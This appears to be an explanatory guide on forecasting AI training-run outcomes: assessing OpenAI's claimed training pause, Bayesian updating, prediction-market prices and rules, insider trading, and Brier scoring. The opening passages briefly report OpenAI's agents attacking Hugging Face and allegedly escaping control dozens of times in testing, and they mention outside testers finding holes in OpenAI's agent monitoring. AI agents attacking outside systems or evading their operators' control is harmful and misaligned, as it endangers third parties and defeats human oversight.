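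There is some outside evidence that the incidents happened. The Securities and Exchange Commission said nobody had accessed non-public information in the case involving its site, and the Education Department said it had found no evidence of any impact on its site or databases. These statements make OpenAI's reason for a pause believable, but neither agency could see whether training had stopped.

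The scope of the September pause is less clear. Condon's report describes a halt to training, while the November claim also covers evaluation. The report calls this the second halt in three months, after one in July that followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), published on 18 August, may describe the July pause. Its headline refers to only "some" training, and the September pause could have been partial too.

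OpenAI's release dates are weak evidence about the pause. GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by mid-November, about seven weeks after the announcement, but OpenAI may have finished training it before the pause, or the pause may have lasted only a few days. Satellite images and power readings wouldn't settle the question either, because the company could have switched the chips to other work.

| Part of the claim | What outsiders can check | What would settle it |
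|---|---|---|
| Training stopped | OpenAI's announcement at the time | Job logs and checkpoint times for every large run |
| Evaluation stopped | Only OpenAI's word | Records of who used the models and which tests they ran |
| The pause covered the top models | The wording of its statements | A list of unreleased models from before the pause, and interviews with the staff who ran them |
| OpenAI added safeguards before resuming | Descriptions of its new safeguards | An outside test of the safeguards, dated before training resumed |
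| The pause had a real competitive cost | Release dates, OpenAI's and its rivals' | The training schedule from before the pause, compared with what happened |

Job logs would be the most useful of these, because a real pause should leave a gap in the checkpoint times. An auditor would also need to know what the chips did during the gap, since a company could stop one run and continue much the same work under another name. The auditor could check OpenAI's own logs against billing records from its cloud providers.

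METR and Redwood Research had already spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing how it monitors its agents, so this kind of access is possible. They found vulnerabilities in the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the ones affecting its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this. The exercise tested monitoring and doesn't show whether training stopped in September.

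Courts may obtain inside evidence first. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing. The state could ask for training records as evidence, although a judge might keep them sealed. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so falsely claiming to have paused training could be illegal.

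A forecaster can reasonably believe that OpenAI stopped some important training in late September, because it announced the pause immediately and many employees would have known if the announcement was false. But without a start date, an end date and a list of the runs affected, the forecaster has almost no basis for estimating how far the pause set OpenAI back against its competitors, or for changing the expected date of its next model.

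On the same day, Anthropic made a claim that should be easier to test. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei had delayed pretraining of the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. An evaluator inside the company could save a copy of the original schedule now and observe when the run begins.

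## Combine the evidence into a forecast and score it

Most evidence about an unfinished run is weak, and several weak items together can look stronger than they are. Giving each item a numerical weight makes this easier to notice. A forecaster can start with the success rate of similar runs, adjust it for each new piece of evidence, and score the forecast when the model comes out.

Suppose Harrow, the invented developer, is training its next model. The forecaster has written down the question in advance: will Harrow put a model on general sale by 30 June 2027 that scores no more than 3 points below the industry trend? A cancelled model counts as a no.

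### Start from similar runs

A reference class is a set of similar past cases whose outcomes give a starting estimate for a new one. Planners first used reference classes for transport projects. *From Nobel Prize to project management* cites research that found the same problems and remedies in many other kinds of project, including IT systems, aerospace and new products.

Nobody publishes a full list of frontier runs that includes the failures, so a forecaster has to build one. Here is a small class of models that their developers planned as flagships:

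| Planned flagship | What happened | On trend? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Opus | Never released | No |
| GPT-4.5 | Released 6 points below the trend line | No |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Never released | No |
| GPT-5 | Released on the line | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Released about 1 point below the line | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Pro version released 1.6 points above the line | Yes |

Three of the four released models (75 per cent) were on trend, but the rate falls to 50 per cent if the two cancelled models are included. It is easy to leave out cancelled models by mistake, because a capability index can't include a model that nobody outside the company could test. Old scores also need to be compared with the trend at the time of release. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* ranks that model 71st of the 242 models Epoch now tracks, but the model ranked first of 136 on the day it came out.

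Renamed models cause a different error. OpenAI had planned Orion as GPT-5, so a class of "models called GPT-5" contains one success and leaves out Orion, which was a miss. Renaming can also add a false failure to the count. xAI didn't release Grok 3.5, but Grok 4 came out about two months after Grok 3.5 was due. If they were the same project, they should count once. It is safest to count training runs or planned products, whatever names the company finally gave them.

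Six cases are very few, and the press covers failures more than successes, so 50 per cent is probably too low. A starting rate of 60 per cent for Harrow seems reasonable, as does anything from 50 to 75 per cent.

Research on large projects is more useful for forecasting delays and costs. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues studied 5,392 IT projects and found that cost overruns follow a power law, in which very large overruns are much more common than in a bell curve. If one project in ten goes more than 50 per cent over budget, then about one in 7 million goes more than 200 per cent over under a bell curve centred on zero, compared with one in 80 under a power law with an exponent of 1.5.

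Those were IT projects and the finding concerns cost, so the numbers don't apply to AI release dates, though the shape of the distribution may well be similar. Most of the Grok models that missed Musk's deadlines were late by weeks, but Grok 5 is nearly a year late. A release-date forecast should therefore leave some probability for a very long delay.

### Update the odds

It is easiest to add evidence if the forecaster converts the probability, p, into odds:

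Odds = p / (1 − p)

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the run is good, divided by the probability of seeing it if the run is poor. "Good" here means the answer to the question will be yes. A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

A 60 per cent probability that the run is good gives odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. A newspaper then reports that people at Harrow find the model disappointing. Suppose such a report is 20 per cent likely if the run is good and 50 per cent likely if it is poor. The likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.50, or 0.4. Multiplying the odds by this ratio lowers them to 0.6, which is a probability of about 38 per cent.

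Counting gives the same result. Of 100 runs like Harrow's, 60 are good and 40 are poor. A bad report appears for 12 of the good runs and 20 of the poor ones. So 12 of the 32 runs with a bad report are good, which is 37.5 per cent.

A week later another newspaper publishes much the same story. If the forecaster multiplies by 0.4 again, the odds fall to 0.24 and the probability to 19 per cent. That would be right only if the second newspaper had found out independently. If the same two employees spoke to both, the forecaster should ask how likely the second story was once the first had appeared. It might be 80 per cent likely if the run is good and 85 per cent if it is poor, since other newsrooms would follow up the first story either way. The ratio is then 0.94, and the probability falls only to 36 per cent. If the reports overlap only in part, the ratio should be between 0.4 and 0.94. For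 example, if the second story added a test result, a ratio of about 0.67 would lower the forecast to 29 per cent.

Then Harrow's chief executive calls the model the company's best yet. Executives nearly always say something like this, so suppose the chance of such a statement is 95 per cent if the run is good and 85 per cent if the run is poor.

| Evidence | Likely if good | Likely if poor | Ratio | New odds | Probability |
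|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | – | – | – | 1.50 | 60% |
| Report of disappointment | 20% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 38% |
| Second report, same sources | – | – | about 1 | 0.60 | 38% |
| Executive's praise | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 0.67 | 40% |

All these inputs are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on some of them:

| Change to one input | Final probability |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
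| Start at 50% | 31% |
| Start at 75% | 57% |
| Bad report 10% likely if the run is good | 25% |
| Bad report 35% likely if the run is good | 54% |
| Second report counted as independent | 21% |
| Praise only 50% likely if the run is poor | 53% |

The base rate matters about as much to the forecast as the newspaper report does, although people usually spend far more time arguing about the report. Praise is evidence of a good model only if it comes from someone who would have stayed quiet or complained about a poor one.

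Forecasters find it hardest to judge how often good runs attract bad reports, because people remember the reports that proved right. In August 2026, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* that Google had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because it struggled to reach internal performance targets. Less than seven weeks later, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave Google a 70 per cent chance of having the best AI model that month. The report may have been accurate, but it was a poor guide to what traders would soon expect of Google. A forecaster who records such cases can base the estimate on a count instead of guessing 20 per cent.

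### Silence, cancelled launches and codenames

Companies say nothing about most of their runs most of the time. If a month without news is 95 per cent likely for a good run and 97 per cent likely for a poor one, the likelihood ratio is 0.98 and the forecast should barely change.

The longer a model is overdue, the stronger the evidence that it is poor. Suppose that once a model is due, a good one has a 10 per cent chance of being released each week and a poor one has a 5 per cent chance. Each week without a release then multiplies the odds that the model is good by 0.90/0.95. If the probability that it is good starts at 60 per cent, it falls to 55 per cent after four weeks, 44 per cent after twelve and 27 per cent after half a year. Silence is also informative when a company breaks a habit, for instance by publishing no scores for a new model after publishing them for every earlier one.

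A cancelled launch settles Harrow's question if it rules out any release by the deadline. It is much weaker evidence that training went badly, because the company may have cancelled for commercial reasons, as Anthropic perhaps did with Claude 3.5 Opus, or because it was short of chips. The evidence is stronger if the company gives a technical reason or staff start again from a new base model.

A new codename, such as "Doug", should hardly change the forecast unless a document gives details of the model, as the Mythos draft did, or the new project replaces the one in the forecast.

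Weak pieces of evidence can add up, but only if they have separate causes. Five independent signs with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 each would multiply the odds by 0.59. But if Harrow cancels a conference talk, misses a blog post and stops posting on social media in the same week, one decision probably explains all three.

### What prediction markets add

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that usually pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so traders and observers often read a price of 70 cents as a 70 per cent probability. The two largest markets for AI questions are Polymarket, where trades settle on a public blockchain, and Kalshi, a regulated US exchange.

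Prediction market prices combine the views of many people, change within minutes and leave a dated record that anyone can score. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* reported Polymarket odds of 75 per cent for a GPT-5 release by 10 August 2025, after press leaks and hints from Altman. OpenAI released it on 7 August. That was a good forecast, but one success can't show whether events given 75 per cent odds happen three times in four.

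Large studies have tested this on other subjects. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le fitted this formula, in which p is the price, P is how often the event happened, and logit is the natural log of the odds:

logit(P) = a + b × logit(p)

If a is zero and b is 1, prices match how often events happen. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 per cent. On Kalshi, the average b rose from 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed to 1.32 more than a month ahead. At 1.32, events priced at 70 cents happen about 75 per cent of the time, and those priced at 20 cents about 14 per cent. The error varied a lot by subject. A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before the result had about an 83 per cent chance of paying out, while short-range weather prices were too far from 50 per cent.

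Le put technology launches in an "Other" group and didn't measure them. So forecasters have no good basis for correcting an AI price up or down, and should instead trust long-range prices less.

Thin trading is another reason for caution. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that markets beat every poll-based model in the US presidential race but were less accurate in little-traded contracts on single House districts. Trading volume varies just as widely among AI contracts. One on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026 drew $1.81 million in trades, while one on the first Arena score of the next Claude Mythos model drew $76,900.

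Markets are much better at predicting whether something will happen than when. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) studied 208 unscheduled geopolitical events on Polymarket. Of the events with a main contract trading one day before the first news report, only 56 per cent had that contract priced at 50 cents or more. For 51 scheduled central-bank decisions, the figure was 100 per cent. Only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned the date. A model launch falls between these two kinds of event, because the company sets a date but usually keeps it secret, so the result may only partly apply.

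Fan and colleagues also warn against judging a market by its accuracy. About 74 per cent of Polymarket's yes/no questions resolve to no, so a market can look accurate simply because all its prices are low. A more useful measure is how many of the events that happened had high prices beforehand.

Polymarket often lists one question with several deadlines, and reading them together gives more information than any single price. Suppose these are the prices for a Harrow release:

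| Released by | Price | Chance by then, if released in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | 36 cents | 45% |
| 30 June 2027 | 64 cents | 80% |
| 31 December 2027 | 80 cents | 100% |

To estimate the chance of a release by a date between two deadlines, Fan and colleagues assume that, if the release hasn't happened yet, it is equally likely on each remaining day. The chance of no release is 64 per cent by the end of March and 36 per cent by the end of June. Halfway between, in mid-May, it is the square root of 0.64 × 0.36, or 48 per cent, so the chance of a release by then is 52 per cent.

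These prices don't measure how good the model will be, but they help check the forecast. Harrow can't meet the trend by 30 June without releasing a model, so the forecast shouldn't exceed the traders' 64 per cent chance of a release unless the forecaster disagrees with them. A forecast of 40 per cent implies that a model released in time has a 63 per cent chance of being on trend (0.40/0.64). That is plausible after a bad report, since 75 per cent of released models in the reference class were on trend.

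If the price of a Harrow contract falls after the report of disappointment, the fall mostly reflects that report, because traders read the same news as everyone else. A forecaster who multiplies the odds for the report and then again for the price counts the same evidence twice. To avoid this, the forecaster can start from the market price and adjust only for facts that traders probably lack, or build a separate forecast and compare it with the price at the end.

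### How the rules distort a price

A contract pays out according to its written rules, which can differ a good deal from its title. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reproduces the rules for a Polymarket question of August 2025. The "best" model was the one with the highest score on the voting site LMArena at noon Eastern time on 31 August, with style control off. This means the score was not corrected for features such as length and formatting. If two companies tied, the one that came first alphabetically won.

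GPT-5 held the top spot on LMArena's text leaderboard when it came out, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5*. Before buying the OpenAI contract, a trader still had to check whether that ranking used style control. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* describes a separate question that Polymarket ran in 2026 with style control on. Two companies could each have the "top" model in the same month if one question used style control and the other didn't.

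This helps explain some odd-looking prices. 吳 (2026) reported in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* that Polymarket traders gave OpenAI less than a 1 per cent chance of having the best model in October 2026, although GPT-6 Astra had tied for first place on Artificial Analysis's index a few weeks before. If that question also used the Arena score, traders were predicting leaderboard votes, and the price was very weak evidence about whether OpenAI's training runs were on trend.

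The outcome of a release question can depend on what the company names the model. For the GPT-5 questions, Polymarket Explorer lists rules that exclude closed betas and anything labelled GPT-4.5. Under such rules, OpenAI could finish training Orion and sell it as GPT-4.5 without the contract paying out.

Kalshi has a market on which company will lead LiveBench's coding ranking at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. It offers $1 contracts on nine companies, all of which pay nothing if another company wins. In August, when 商傳媒 described the market, a model from the unlisted company Abacus.AI was in fifth place. A panel of eight experts gave unlisted companies a 9.5 per cent chance of winning. By that estimate, fair prices for the nine contracts would total about 90 cents.

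Even rules that look clear need interpretation. The law firm Steptoe describes how Polymarket and Kalshi disagreed about whether Cardi B had "performed" at the Super Bowl when she danced and mouthed lyrics without a microphone. Polymarket said yes, and Kalshi took a narrower view. The word "released" could cause the same kind of dispute if a developer opens a model to only some paying customers.

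### Trading on inside knowledge

Employees of an AI company may know a release date that traders are guessing at. In December 2025 The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them. The timing is suspicious, but outsiders had also heard that a release was close.

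OpenAI has confirmed a separate case, in which it dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't reveal what the employee had bet on. Gizmodo adds that the data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and Sora, OpenAI's video model. The firm based those flags on trading patterns, and nobody has shown who owned the accounts.

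In the largest case at an AI developer, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged a Google engineer with fraud and money laundering in May 2026. Prosecutors allege that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million. The bets concerned Google's list of the year's most-searched people, not AI models (Fortune, 2026). A court has yet to test the allegations.

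In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir (2026) looked for a wider pattern on Polymarket by screening two years of trades for large, well-timed and profitable bets. They flagged 210,718 account-market pairs. The flagged traders won 69.9 per cent of the time and made about $143 million in unusual profits. One case involved OpenAI's web browser. Part of the high win rate probably comes from using profit to select the accounts, and Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that some of the patterns could be coincidence.

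Insider trading can help someone who only reads the prices. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* argues that these markets depend on people who know more than others, and a price that jumps because an employee knows the launch date is a better forecast, though the traders on the other side lose money. Watching for suspicious accounts may help outsiders less than they hope. Fan and colleagues found that adding recent buying by new, large or unusually skilled accounts to the current price didn't improve predictions. They studied geopolitical events, where fewer people may know the date than at an AI company.

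A sudden rise in a prediction market price a few days before a rumoured launch is some evidence about the launch date. It is very little evidence about how good the model is, unless the contract depends on a score.

### Score the forecast

Suppose Harrow releases its model on 10 June 2027 and it scores 1 point above the trend line. The answer is yes, and the forecaster had given that a 40 per cent chance.

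The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate alone | 60% | 0.16 |
| Final forecast | 40% | 0.36 |
| Second report counted as independent | 21% | 0.62 |

The forecaster would have done better to ignore the news. Still, one bad score doesn't show that the method failed, because events with a 40 per cent chance should happen four times in ten. If the true chance is 40 per cent, someone who says so will have an average score of 0.24 over many forecasts, and someone who says 60 per cent will average 0.28. Telling them apart with confidence would take roughly 100 independent forecasts. Five questions about one run aren't five independent forecasts, because one delay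 could change all the answers.

Real forecasts can be compared the same way. In August, Kalshi's traders put Anthropic's chance of leading the LiveBench coding ranking at the end of 2026 at nearly 60 per cent, while the panel of experts put it at 35 per cent. If Anthropic leads, the traders will score about 0.16 and the panel 0.42. If it doesn't, the traders will score about 0.36 and the panel 0.12.

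### Find the input that misled

Once the result is known, the forecaster should review the inputs, starting with the one that moved the forecast furthest in the wrong direction. For Harrow, that was the report of disappointment.

| Where the error lay | What later evidence would show | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The employees had no access to the scores, or the scores were never poor | Give that outlet's anonymous reports a ratio closer to 1 |
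| Baseline | The model did miss a target, but the target was well above the trend | Ask what "disappointing" meant before using the report |
| Inference | The report was accurate, but good runs often attract such reports | Raise the probability of a bad report for a good run |

Suppose Harrow's technical report shows that the company had aimed for 8 points above the trend. The employees were right to be disappointed, and the newspaper reported them correctly, but the forecaster mistook a missed internal target for a result below the industry trend. If the forecaster had noticed this and assigned a 35 per cent chance to seeing such a newspaper report after a good run, the final forecast would have been 54 per cent and the Brier score 0.21.

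The review also has to cover forecasts that scored well, or the forecaster will correct only the errors that led to bad scores. If Harrow had missed the trend because of a fire at its data centre, the 40 per cent forecast would have earned a good score of 0.16, but the newspaper's sources would still have been talking about the wrong target.

One case should change the inputs only a little. If the original 20 per cent came from two of ten good runs drawing bad reports, adding Harrow makes it three of eleven, or 27 per cent. The next time a newspaper reports that a model has disappointed its makers, the forecast should fall from the same starting rate of 60 per cent to 45 per cent, instead of to 38.
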